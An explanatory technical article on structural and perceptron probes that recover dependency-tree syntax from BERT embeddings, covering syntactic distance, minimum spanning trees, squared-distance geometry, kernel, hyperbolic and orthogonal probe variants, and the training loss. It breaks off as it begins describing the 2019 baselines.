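# Structural and perceptron probes for syntax in BERT-style language models

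## Dependency trees, contextual embeddings and probes

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger model to test whether those vectors encode some property of language. The structural probe and the perceptron probe are probes for syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each is trained to recover a sentence's syntactic tree from the vectors that a language model, usually BERT or one of its relatives, computes for the words. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. A year later, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared it with a 2005 parsing method that has exactly the same parameters, in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) called that method the perceptron probe in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*.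 Structural probing is still used, for example in *Derivational Probing* (2025), to follow how syntactic structure builds up from layer to layer.

Researchers often cite a good probe score as evidence that a language model has learned syntax. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends considerably on what the probe takes as input and what it must predict.

### From a sentence to vectors

BERT is a language model from Google. Its tokenizer splits text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually a single piece, while a rarer one is split into several. For each piece, the model looks up a learned vector, then adds a vector for the piece's position and another for the sentence it belongs to, since an input may contain two sentences. This sum, called layer 0, does not depend on the neighbouring words.

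Each layer above layer 0 recomputes every vector by self-attention, which mixes into the vector at each position a weighted share of the information at all the other positions, to the left and to the right. BERT-base has 12 such layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A sentence of five one-piece words yields 120 word vectors in BERT-large, one per word per layer, not counting layer 0.

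These vectors are called contextual embeddings because BERT computes a new vector for a word in each sentence it appears in. Older methods such as word2vec gave the word "dog" the same vector every time. BERT maps a sentence (w_1, …, w_n) to a sequence of vectors (h_1, …, h_n), where h_i is the d-dimensional embedding of word i at a chosen layer.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the source. Neither task involved syntactic trees, so if BERT's vectors encode them, the model learned them because they help with tasks of this sort.

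Linguists annotate words, but BERT produces vectors for word pieces. Hewitt and Manning therefore represent each word by the average of the vectors for its pieces. For example, if the tokenizer splits a word into two pieces with vectors u and v, the word's embedding is (u + v)/2. Because of this averaging, they regard their scores as a lower bound on BERT's performance.

### Heads, dependents and treebanks

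A dependency tree links every word of a sentence except one, the root, to another word, called its head. The linked word is a dependent of its head, and the link between them is an edge. In "The dog chased a cat", the root is "chased". Its dependents are its subject "dog" and its object "cat", and each noun has its article as a dependent. A tree on n words always has n − 1 edges, so this five-word sentence has four: The–dog, dog–chased, chased–cat and cat–a.

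This analysis follows the guidelines in Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, which treat content words as heads and attach function words, such as articles, to them as leaves. The example forms a single chain, The–dog–chased–cat–a, but most trees branch. Adding "black" before "cat" would give the noun three neighbours.

A probe needs thousands of sentences already annotated with trees. A corpus of such sentences is called a treebank, and the tree it gives for a sentence is the gold tree. Nearly all the data in this field comes from two treebanks. The older is the Penn Treebank, which *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes as over 4.5 million words of American English, more than half of them with a skeletal syntactic analysis. Hewitt and Manning used its sentences, with trees in the Stanford Dependencies scheme.

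The other, Universal Dependencies, is a collection of treebanks from an open project that applies one annotation scheme, based on the Stanford one, to nearly 200 languages. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used version 2.4, from May 2019, which held 146 treebanks in 83 languages according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. The collection has grown a great deal since, and *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026) lists 2,337,062 sentences and some 38 million words.

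*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that each edge in a complete dependency tree has a direction and a label, which distinguish head from dependent and subject from object. Both probes ignore direction and labels and aim to recover only which words are connected by an edge in the gold tree. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees of this kind, by Cayley's formula n^(n−2).

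### Syntactic distance

The syntactic distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them in the undirected gold tree. The running example has ten pairs of words and so ten distances:

| | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | | | 2 | 1 |
| **a** | | | | 1 |

Linear distance, the number of positions between two words in the sentence, often matches their distance in the tree, but not always. "Chased" and "a" are adjacent in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree, while "chased" and "cat" share an edge despite the word between them.

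In longer sentences the gap can be wide, and it matters for meaning. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but it means that the chef was out of food. In the post's tree, "chef" is one edge from "was" and "store" is four edges away. A model that tracks those distances can better predict how the text continues.

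Probes can work with distances instead of the tree itself because vectors also have distances between them, and because the table of distances and the tree are interchangeable for this purpose. Hall Maudslay and colleagues state this equivalence as a proposition, and the proof is short.

A dependency tree is connected and has no loops, so exactly one path joins any two words without doubling back. The number of edges on that path is the distance between the two words, so the tree determines the full table of pairwise distances.

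The tree can be recovered from the table of distances by drawing an edge between every two words whose distance is 1, and no others. If two words share an edge in the tree, that edge is the path between them, so their distance is 1 and the procedure joins them. If they don't, the path has at least two edges, so their distance is at least 2 and the procedure leaves them unjoined. Two different trees therefore can't have the same table, because the procedure produces only one tree from each table.

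The equivalence holds only for tables that come from trees, and most tables of numbers do not. For example, three words that all lie at distance 1 from one another form a triangle, which contains a loop and so is not a tree. A probe's predictions will almost never form an exact tree table, and hardly any of them will equal exactly 1, so the drawing rule is useless on them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues observe, however, that the order of the values is enough to recover the tree. In a true table, the n − 1 edges of the tree are the n − 1 smallest entries. The spanning tree with the smallest total distance uses only those entries, and it stays the smallest under any rescaling that preserves the order.

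### Prim's algorithm: from distances to a tree

The minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the smallest total distance that joins all the words without a loop. Both probes use it to turn their predictions into trees because it exists for any table of distances, however irregular.

The usual way to find the minimum spanning tree is the method in Prim (1957), *Shortest Connection Networks And Some Generalizations*. Vojtěch Jarník had published the same method in 1930. Prim worked on the cost of leased telephone lines, and his opening example joins Washington and the 48 state capitals with the least total length of line. The procedure starts from any point, and each step adds the shortest link between a connected point and an unconnected one. Connecting all n points takes n − 1 steps.

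Suppose a probe has predicted these (invented) distances for the running example:

| | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| **dog** | | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| **chased** | | | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| **a** | | | | 0.7 |

The tree can be built outward from "The". Its nearest word is "dog", at 0.8, so the first edge is The–dog. The shortest link from either of these words to a new one is dog–chased, at 1.2. The next edge is chased–cat, at 1.3, which is shorter than chased–a at 1.6 and dog–cat at 1.7. The last word, "a", joins to "cat", its nearest connected word, at 0.7. The edges total 4.0 and form the gold tree, although no entry in the table is a whole number.

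If only the chased–cat prediction changes, to 1.8, the shortest link at the third step is chased–a, at 1.6, and "cat" then joins through "a". The resulting tree is The–dog–chased–a–cat, which links the words in sentence order. It still contains three of the four gold edges, so its UUAS, the share of gold edges recovered, is 75%.

The greedy choice is safe because some tree with the smallest total length always includes the shortest link between the connected words and the rest. If such a tree leaves that link out, adding it creates a loop, which must cross between the two groups by another link that is at least as long. Removing that other link keeps all the words connected without increasing the total length. Prim also concluded that the tree with the smallest sum of lengths has the smallest sum of squared lengths, provided no length is negative. Both probes predict distance as the squared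 length of the difference between two transformed word vectors, and the squaring does not change the resulting tree.

### Floyd–Warshall: from a tree to distances

Training and scoring also require the opposite conversion, since a treebank supplies edges and not distances. Hall Maudslay and colleagues use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm here, and *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) suggests it too. It begins with a table that has 0 for each word with itself, 1 for each edge and infinity everywhere else. Then it goes through the words one at a time. For each word k it checks every pair (i, j) and asks whether a detour through k is shorter than the best route so far:

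d(i, j) ← min( d(i, j), d(i, k) + d(k, j) )

In the running example, using "The" as an intermediate word gives no new distances because it has only one neighbour. "Dog" gives The–chased = 1 + 1 = 2. "Chased" gives dog–cat = 2 and, using the The–chased distance, The–cat = 2 + 1 = 3. "A" gives no new distances. "Cat" gives the last three: chased–a = 2, dog–a = 3 and The–a = 4. Together with the four edges, these make up the ten distances. The running time grows with the cube of the sentence length, which is manageable for sentences of ordinary length.

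### Probes and parsers

To train a probe, researchers run sentences from a treebank through the language model and store the embeddings from one layer, without changing the model's parameters. They fit the probe to predict the gold trees of the training sentences from these embeddings, then score it on held-out sentences. If the probe scores well, researchers infer that the embeddings already contained the syntactic structure.

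Like a probe, a parser turns a sentence into a tree, and many modern parsers also take BERT's vectors as input. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found little consensus in the literature on how probes differ from parsers, and concluded that the main difference is "researcher intent". Someone who builds a parser wants correct trees and may use any means to get them, while someone who trains a probe uses the trees to learn about the embeddings.

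This purpose is also why researchers keep probes small. A sufficiently powerful network with enough training data could learn to parse from almost any input that identifies the words, so its success would reveal little about BERT. Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe. They chose a single matrix to test a narrower claim, that one linear transformation of the embedding space makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree. The matrix is small relative to the model. On BERT-large, it has up to 1,024 × 1,024 entries, a little over a million, while the model has 340 million parameters.

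Hewitt's post concedes that a probe can settle only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that this particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax. With a linear probe, a low score may mean that the structure is absent or that it is present in a form no linear map can extract.

Probes with the same number of parameters can still differ in their training objective. The structural and perceptron probes, for example, both learn a matrix of the same form. The structural probe is trained to make the predicted distance between every two words match their syntactic distance. The perceptron probe is trained only to make the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances equal the gold tree, so the distances themselves need not match.

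## The distance function both probes learn

Both probes compute the distance between two words in two steps. They multiply the difference between the words' embeddings by a matrix B, then take the squared length of the result:

d_B(w_i, w_j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

B has k rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. Training adjusts only the entries of B. Multiplying by B turns a vector of d numbers into a vector of k numbers, so the probe can use at most k dimensions.

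In a toy case with d = 3 and k = 2, let the rows of B be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). If the embeddings of two words differ by (1, 0.5, 0), B maps this difference to (1, 1), and the predicted distance is 1² + 1² = 2.

### The same distance as a quadratic form

Write x for the difference h_i − h_j. The squared length of a vector is its dot product with itself, so

‖Bx‖² = (Bx)ᵀ(Bx) = xᵀBᵀBx = xᵀAx, where A = BᵀB.

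The last expression is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of the coordinates of x, whose weights are the entries of A. In the toy case it is x₁² + 4x₂² + x₃² + 2x₁x₃, which again gives 2 for the difference (1, 0.5, 0).

The d-by-d matrix A is symmetric and has rank at most k. It is also positive semi-definite, meaning that xᵀAx is never negative. Hall Maudslay and colleagues prove this by noting that xᵀAx equals the squared length of Bx, which cannot be negative. Conversely, every positive semi-definite matrix of rank at most k factors into BᵀB, so learning B means choosing how to measure length in the embedding space. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* identifies this as metric learning, a problem with an established literature.

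A metric is symmetric, never negative, and zero only between a point and itself. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The unsquared length ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖ can be zero for two words with different embeddings, because B maps some non-zero differences to zero whenever k is smaller than d. The toy matrix, for example, maps (1, 0, −1) to (0, 0). Hewitt and Manning therefore call the unsquared length a pseudometric. The squared length can also break the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances of the two shorter steps add up to only 2.

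A probe with k = 64 has 64 × 768 = 49,152 parameters on BERT-base and 65,536 on BERT-large. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also use the squared distance with k = 64 and fit a separate matrix at each depth of the model.

### Why the length is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that the squared length consistently worked better than the unsquared length, even though the unsquared length looks like the more natural match for steps in a tree, since both obey the triangle inequality. They left the reason open but suggested that it might lie in the gradients during training. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a geometric reason: most trees do not fit into ordinary Euclidean space unless the distances are squared.

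Unsquared lengths cannot fit a tree exactly if any word has three or more neighbours. In "The dog chased a black cat", the neighbours of "cat" are "chased", "a" and "black". An exact fit would put each of them 1 away from "cat" and 2 away from the other two. Since "chased" and "a" would be 2 apart and each 1 away from "cat", "cat" would have to be the midpoint of the line between them. By the same reasoning, "cat" would also be the midpoint between "chased" and "black". "A" and "black" would then be at the same point, although the tree puts them 2 apart. This argument holds in any number of dimensions. Only chains fit exactly, such as the tree for the same sentence without "black".

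With squared lengths, every tree fits. The construction places the root at the origin and gives each edge its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Every other word then sits one unit step from its head, in the direction of the edge that joins them. The construction therefore takes n − 1 dimensions for n words, one for each edge. For the six-word example, the coordinates are:

| Word | chased–dog | dog–The | chased–cat | cat–a | cat–black |
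|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **chased** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **The** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **black** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The path in the tree from one word to another has m edges, and each edge contributes one unit step, forwards or backwards, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the two words' vectors is therefore m. For example, the vectors for "The" and "black" differ by (1, 1, −1, 0, −1), whose squared length is 4, and four edges separate the words in the tree. The vectors for "A" and "black" differ by (0, 0, 0, 1, −1), whose squared length is 2, and two edges separate them.

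Biologists have used the same construction for evolutionary trees. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (Layer and Rhodes, 2016) proves that n points placed this way always span exactly n − 1 dimensions. A word at the end of a branch is alone on its side of the edge connecting it to the tree, so it adds a dimension that the other words do not span. Removing such words one at a time until one remains therefore removes n − 1 dimensions. Any other exact arrangement is the same figure rotated, reflected or shifted, so none can use fewer. The paper also shows that no three of the points form an obtuse angle, so when the fit is exact, squared distances obey the triangle inequality, as tree distances do.

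Squaring is also the lowest power that works for every tree. Suppose the length raised to some power p equals the tree distance, and consider a centre with several neighbours. Each neighbour lies at length 1 from the centre, and any two neighbours must be 2^(1/p) apart. If p is below 2, this is more than √2, so any two neighbours must form an obtuse angle at the centre. Only a limited number of neighbours can be that far apart, because among m unit vectors some pair is always at a squared distance of at most 2 + 2/(m − 1). At p = 1.5 the required squared distance is about 2.52, but the limit for five neighbours is 2.5, so a word with five neighbours rules out that power. Ruling out powers closer to 2 takes more neighbours, but every power below 2 fails for some number of them. A result of the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg shows that powers above 2 work for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues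 know of no simple way to describe the resulting arrangement.

These results concern exact distances, but a probe can recover the tree without them. If three neighbours of "cat" are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 around it, they are about 1.73 from one another instead of the 2 that the tree requires, yet the minimum spanning tree is still correct. Squaring therefore matters most for the structural probe, which is trained to match the distances. For a given B, squaring does not change the predicted tree.

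### Random steps instead of perpendicular ones

The exact construction requires a different direction for each edge in a sentence. Coenen and colleagues show that random directions work nearly as well. In their "random branch" embedding, each word's vector is its head's vector plus a random vector whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distances between words approximately match their distances in the tree.

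The difference between the vectors of two words m edges apart is a sum of m independent random steps, so each of its coordinates has variance m/d. Its squared length then has mean m and standard deviation m√(2/d), so the typical error is about 5% of the distance in 768 dimensions and about 18% in 64. The paper's theorem gives a different standard deviation, √(m/2k), which does not follow from the distribution in its proof.

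A network could build such an arrangement from local information, because placing a word requires only its head's position and a new random step. This makes a squared-distance encoding of trees plausible, but it is not evidence that BERT builds one this way. The embeddings also depart systematically from the ideal, in which two words that share an edge are at squared distance 1. Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and found that the average squared distance between such words ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on their grammatical relation.

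Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss the possibility that the transformed difference between two linked words encodes their relation, such as an adjective modifying a noun. If the difference depended only on the relation, two adjectives modifying the same noun would be mapped to the same point, even though they are two edges apart in the parse tree. So part of each difference would have to be specific to the edge.

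### How many dimensions the probe needs

In their main experiments, Hewitt and Manning used a square B, so the probe could use every dimension of the embeddings. They then trained probes with smaller values of k on BERT-base, BERT-large and ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks. In all three models, raising k beyond 64 or 128 did not improve UUAS further. For BERT-base, 64 is about 8% of the embedding dimensions. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, tried ranks from 1 to 256 and found the same plateau.

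By the n − 1 bound, 64 dimensions can hold the exact distances of any sentence of up to 65 words, so sentences of ordinary length do not require a larger k. A 50-word sentence, for example, needs 49 dimensions.

The theorem doesn't explain the plateau. It describes points that can be placed freely for each sentence, whereas a probe applies the same matrix to every sentence's embeddings, which BERT has already computed. The theorem also concerns exact distances, while UUAS depends only on the tree, and recovering the tree may take fewer dimensions. For example, the three neighbours of "cat" can be spaced evenly around it in a plane, which is enough to recover the tree, but matching their exact distances takes three dimensions. Hewitt and Manning noted that the required rank was similar across the three models but did not explain why.

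### A kernel in place of the dot product

One way to look for structure that a linear map misses, without adding parameters, is to change how the probe compares the transformed vectors. A kernel κ is a function that scores the similarity of two vectors, and a suitable kernel defines a distance:

distance² = κ(h_i, h_i) − 2κ(h_i, h_j) + κ(h_j, h_j)

If κ is the dot product of Bh_i and Bh_j, this is the original squared distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* tests three alternatives:

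- The polynomial kernel adds a constant to the dot product and raises the sum to a power.
- The sigmoid kernel scales and shifts the dot product, then applies the tanh function.
- The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets the scale.

The experiment used the last layer of multilingual BERT and up to 12,000 sentences per language from Universal Dependencies. The RBF kernel, combined with a penalty on A during training, significantly raised UUAS in all six languages. Its effect on DSpr, the rank correlation between predicted and syntactic distances, was mixed:

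| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Gain | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 2.60 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 4.81 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 3.18 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 3.24 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 8.44 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 2.80 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

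The polynomial kernel raised UUAS only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel lowered it in every language. The paper concludes that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. It links the RBF kernel's success to self-attention, which also weights pairs of words by an exponential of a dot product. The two formulas match only if the transformed vectors all have length 1 and one matrix replaces the two that attention uses.

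The RBF formula itself points to a simpler reading. Write δ for the original squared distance ‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖². The squared RBF distance is then

2 − 2 exp(−δ / 2σ²)

The RBF distance always increases with δ, so it ranks word pairs in the same order as δ does. For any given B, the linear and RBF probes therefore produce the same minimum spanning tree. The RBF probe's gain in UUAS must come from training, which produced a B that is better for recovering trees.

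With σ = 1, the function maps δ values of 1, 4 and 9 to about 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98, and its output never exceeds 2. The probe therefore cannot match syntactic distances of 3 or more, and its gradient fades for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on nearby words. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* gives this as a possible reason for the better UUAS and the uneven DSpr.

Pal and Pawar could not reproduce the kernel probe because they found its description of the distance unclear. They built a different version that applies the non-linear function to each word's transformed vector separately, then measures the distance between the results. On the last layer of BERT, their RBF probe scored 69.71 UUAS and the linear probe scored 66.65. On BERT-large the scores were closer, at 60.77 and 60.10.

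### Hyperbolic distance

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, changed the space itself. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with radius, much as the number of nodes in a full tree grows with its depth. Their probe uses the Poincaré ball, a model of this space in which all points lie within distance 1 of the origin and true distances stretch towards the boundary. One way to write the distance between two points p and q is

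d(p, q) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖p − q‖² / ((1 − ‖p‖²)(1 − ‖q‖²)) )

A point halfway to the boundary is about 1.1 from the origin, and a point 99% of the way there is about 5.3 away.

The probe first uses a matrix to map an embedding to a 64-dimensional vector v. It moves v into the ball by rescaling its length to tanh ‖v‖, which is always below 1. It then applies a 64-by-64 matrix, which is redundant in theory but stabilises training. The predicted distance is the squared hyperbolic distance. On BERT-base, the two matrices have 53,248 parameters, compared with 589,824 for a linear probe with a square B.

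On the Penn Treebank, the hyperbolic probe raised UUAS from 79.8 to 83.7 on layer 7 of BERT-base and from 81.7 to 85.9 on layer 16 of BERT-large. DSpr rose by 0.03 in both cases. The advantage was larger on long sentences. As Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature of the space towards zero, the scores fell back to those of the linear probe.

Unlike the RBF distance, the hyperbolic distance depends on where two words lie as well as on how far apart they are, so the same first matrix can yield a different tree. Even so, the gain may owe more to non-linearity in general than to hyperbolic geometry. Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary Euclidean probes with two matrices and a simple non-linear function between them. This table gives the UUAS of each version:

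| Input vectors | No non-linearity | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |

All three non-linear Euclidean probes did at least as well on BERT as the hyperbolic one. They also gained about three points on layer 0 of ELMo, whose vectors contain no information about context, while the hyperbolic probe scored slightly lower there than the linear version. The case for hyperbolic space therefore depends on this selectivity rather than on its BERT score. Euclidean space has enough dimensions for the trees at this rank, since squared distances in 64 dimensions can exactly represent any tree of up to 65 words. Hyperbolic space has a clearer advantage when there are few dimensions. In two dimensions, with training on word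 depth as well as distance, the hyperbolic probe reached 40.5 UUAS and the Euclidean one 24.3.

### A rotation and a scaling vector

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, kept the linear distance and rewrote it so that each dimension has a weight of its own. Any matrix B factors into UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect vectors without changing lengths, and D is diagonal. U acts last, so it has no effect on the predicted distance and drops out. With s for the diagonal of D and v_l for the columns of V, what remains is

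d_B(w_i, w_j) = Σ_l s_l² (v_l · (h_i − h_j))²

The probe rotates the embedding space, multiplies each new coordinate by its entry in the scaling vector s, and sums the squares. When B is square, this can represent exactly the same distance functions as before. For BERT-large, the rotation has 523,776 degrees of freedom and the scaling vector adds 1,024. The total, 524,800, equals the number of independent entries in the symmetric matrix A.

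In practice, Limisiewicz and Mareček train V as an ordinary matrix, with a penalty that pushes it towards orthogonality. They acknowledge that the training loss is no longer convex in this form, so training could settle on a solution that is not the best one. On BERT-large and an English treebank, the orthogonal probe still scored about the same as the standard probe, with a DSpr of 0.842 against 0.843 and a UUAS of 82.47 against 82.29. When they trained the scaling vector alone, without the rotation, DSpr fell to 0.513, which shows that the syntactic information does not line up with BERT's original coordinates.

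The split is useful because the weights show which dimensions the probe uses. Most of the weights shrank to almost zero in training. For syntactic distance, 189 of the 1,024 dimensions remained, and discarding the rest left DSpr unchanged. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights reduced the number to 76, with a DSpr of 0.835, and a stronger penalty reduced it to 21, with a DSpr of 0.784. These counts are roughly consistent with the plateau at 64 or 128 dimensions, though that plateau was in UUAS.

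A shared rotation also lets researchers compare tasks. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one rotation with separate scaling vectors for several kinds of distance, including distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. In layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe used 126 dimensions for syntactic distance and 131 for WordNet distance, with none in common. It used 70 for linear distance, including 23 that it also used for syntactic distance. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute this overlap to the fact that word positions are often enough to infer dependency edges.

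## How the structural probe is trained and what it found in BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained a separate structural probe on each layer of each language model. Each probe learns its matrix B from the distances between all word pairs in the training sentences.

### The training loop

Training leaves the language model's parameters fixed and changes only B. It repeats these steps:

1. Run a sentence of n words through the language model and keep the embeddings h_1, …, h_n from one layer.
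2. For every pair of words, take the syntactic distance Δ_ij from the gold tree.
3. For the same pairs, compute the predicted distance with the current B.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two distances.
5. Divide the sum by n², the square of the sentence length.
6. After 20 sentences, add their results together and adjust B to reduce the total.

Over the whole training set, the aim is to find the B that minimises

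Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i<j} | Δ_ij − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

The outer sum runs over sentences and the inner sum over the pairs of words in each. Hewitt and Manning count every pair in both orders, which doubles the loss but leaves the best B unchanged.

Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating the loss. A 5-word sentence has 10 pairs of words and a 50-word sentence has 1,225, so without the division, the long sentence would count more than 120 times as much at the same average error per pair. With it, their weights are 10/25 = 0.40 and 1,225/2,500 = 0.49.

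Hewitt and Manning adjusted B using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.001. After each epoch, or full pass through the training sentences, they computed the loss on a separate development set. If it had not reached a new minimum, they restarted Adam with a tenth of the learning rate. Training ran for at most 40 epochs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard split of the Penn Treebank has 39,831 training sentences, 1,700 development sentences and 2,416 test sentences. With batches of 20, a training set of that size gives about 2,000 adjustments per epoch and at most about 80,000 in total.

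### A worked example: Prediction 1

Suppose that partway through training, the probe predicts these distances for "The dog chased a cat":

| Prediction 1 | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | | | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| **a** | | | | 1 |

Eight of the ten distances are exact. The chased–cat distance is 1.4 but should be 1, and the chased–a distance is 1.3 but should be 2. The errors sum to 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and dividing by 5² gives a loss of 0.044.

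Training lowers the predicted distance between "chased" and "cat" and raises the one between "chased" and "a". Because the loss uses absolute errors, it pushes both predictions equally hard, even though one error is nearly twice the other. With squared errors, the larger error would produce the stronger push.

Training changes the predicted distances by changing B. If x is the difference between the two words' embeddings, a plain gradient step of size η on this pair alone would multiply the transformed difference Bx by 1 − 2η‖x‖²/n² when the predicted distance is too long, and by 1 + 2η‖x‖²/n² when it is too short. The step changes the length of Bx without changing its direction. All pairs in the training set share the same B, so the final B is a compromise among them. A step that improves the chased–cat distance can also disturb the eight distances that were already exact, as well as distances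 in other sentences.

In Prediction 1, chased–a is shorter than chased–cat, so the minimum spanning tree links "chased" to "a" and recovers only three of the four gold edges. If the two distances change at the same rate, they meet at 1.35. Just past that point the tree is entirely correct, but the summed error has only fallen from 1.1 to about 1.0. Training therefore continues to adjust the distances until chased–cat reaches 1 and chased–a reaches 2.

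Predictions that give a wrong tree can even have a lower loss than predictions that give the right one. If a probe predicted exactly twice the syntactic distance for every pair, its minimum spanning tree would be the gold tree. But the ten gold distances add up to 20, so its summed error would also be 20, compared with 1.1 for Prediction 1.

### The hypothesis behind the loss

Hewitt and Manning made the test this strict deliberately. Their reviewers pointed out that a probe could instead predict each word's head, as some parsers do. Hewitt and Manning replied that they wanted to test an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the vectors encode the distance between every pair of words in the tree. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt uses the term "syntax distance hypothesis" for the claim that one linear transformation reveals these distances.

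Most terms in the loss therefore come from pairs of words that share no edge. In a 21-word sentence, for example, only 20 of the 210 pairs share one. A model could encode every word's head perfectly and still do badly on the other pairs, so a high loss is weak evidence that syntax is absent. A low loss is evidence that the vectors reflect both the edges and how far apart words are across the whole tree.

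### Why the loss is convex

The structural probe's loss is convex when it is written in terms of A = BᵀB and the rank is unrestricted. This means that the loss at the midpoint between any two values of A is never more than the average of the losses at those two values, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

For a single pair of words, the predicted distance is xᵀAx. This is a sum of the entries of A, each multiplied by a fixed product of two coordinates of x, so it is linear in A. The error |Δ − xᵀAx| is therefore the absolute value of an affine function of A, which is convex. The full loss is a sum of these errors with positive weights, so it is also convex. The average of two positive semi-definite matrices is positive semi-definite, so the midpoint between any two permitted values of A is also permitted.

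Adam adjusts B rather than A, and the loss is not convex in B. In one dimension, with x = 1 and a syntactic distance of 1, the loss is |1 − b²|, which has minima at b = 1 and b = −1 and a peak between them at 0. When B is square, training still can't get trapped in a local minimum that isn't global, because a small change in B can produce any permitted small change in A. If no small change in B lowers the loss, then no small change in A does either, and because the loss is convex in A, that A is a global minimum. Different runs can still end with different matrices B.

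Limiting the rank removes this guarantee, because the average of two matrices of rank k can have rank up to 2k. For example, the 2-by-2 matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. The guarantee applies to Hewitt and Manning's main results, which come from square matrices, but not to the many later probes with k = 64. Even where it applies, it covers only the training loss, and the B with the lowest loss may not recover the most edges.

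### The depth probe

The distances between words do not show which word in a linked pair is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. In the running example, "chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "cat" have depth 1, and the two articles have depth 2. The head of any edge is the word with the smaller depth. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the two probes in this way to build directed trees.

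The depth probe has its own matrix B and predicts depth as the squared length of the transformed embedding, ‖Bh_i‖². Its loss is

Σ_s (1/n_s) Σ_i | depth(w_i) − ‖Bh_i‖² |

Here the division is by n rather than n², since a sentence has one depth per word.

In the exact construction with perpendicular edges, the root sits at the origin, so the same coordinates give both correct distances and correct depths. For real embeddings, an exact depth probe would have to map the root of every sentence to the origin. An exact distance probe could place each sentence anywhere in the space, because moving all its words by the same amount changes the lengths of their vectors but not the distances between them. Hewitt and Manning trained the two matrices separately, so their results don't show whether a single transformation could give both distances and depths.

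### The 2019 results and their baselines

A probe may score well because the embeddings encode trees or because simpler information is enough to guess many of their edges. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines that contain information that is useful for parsing but should not be enough for it.

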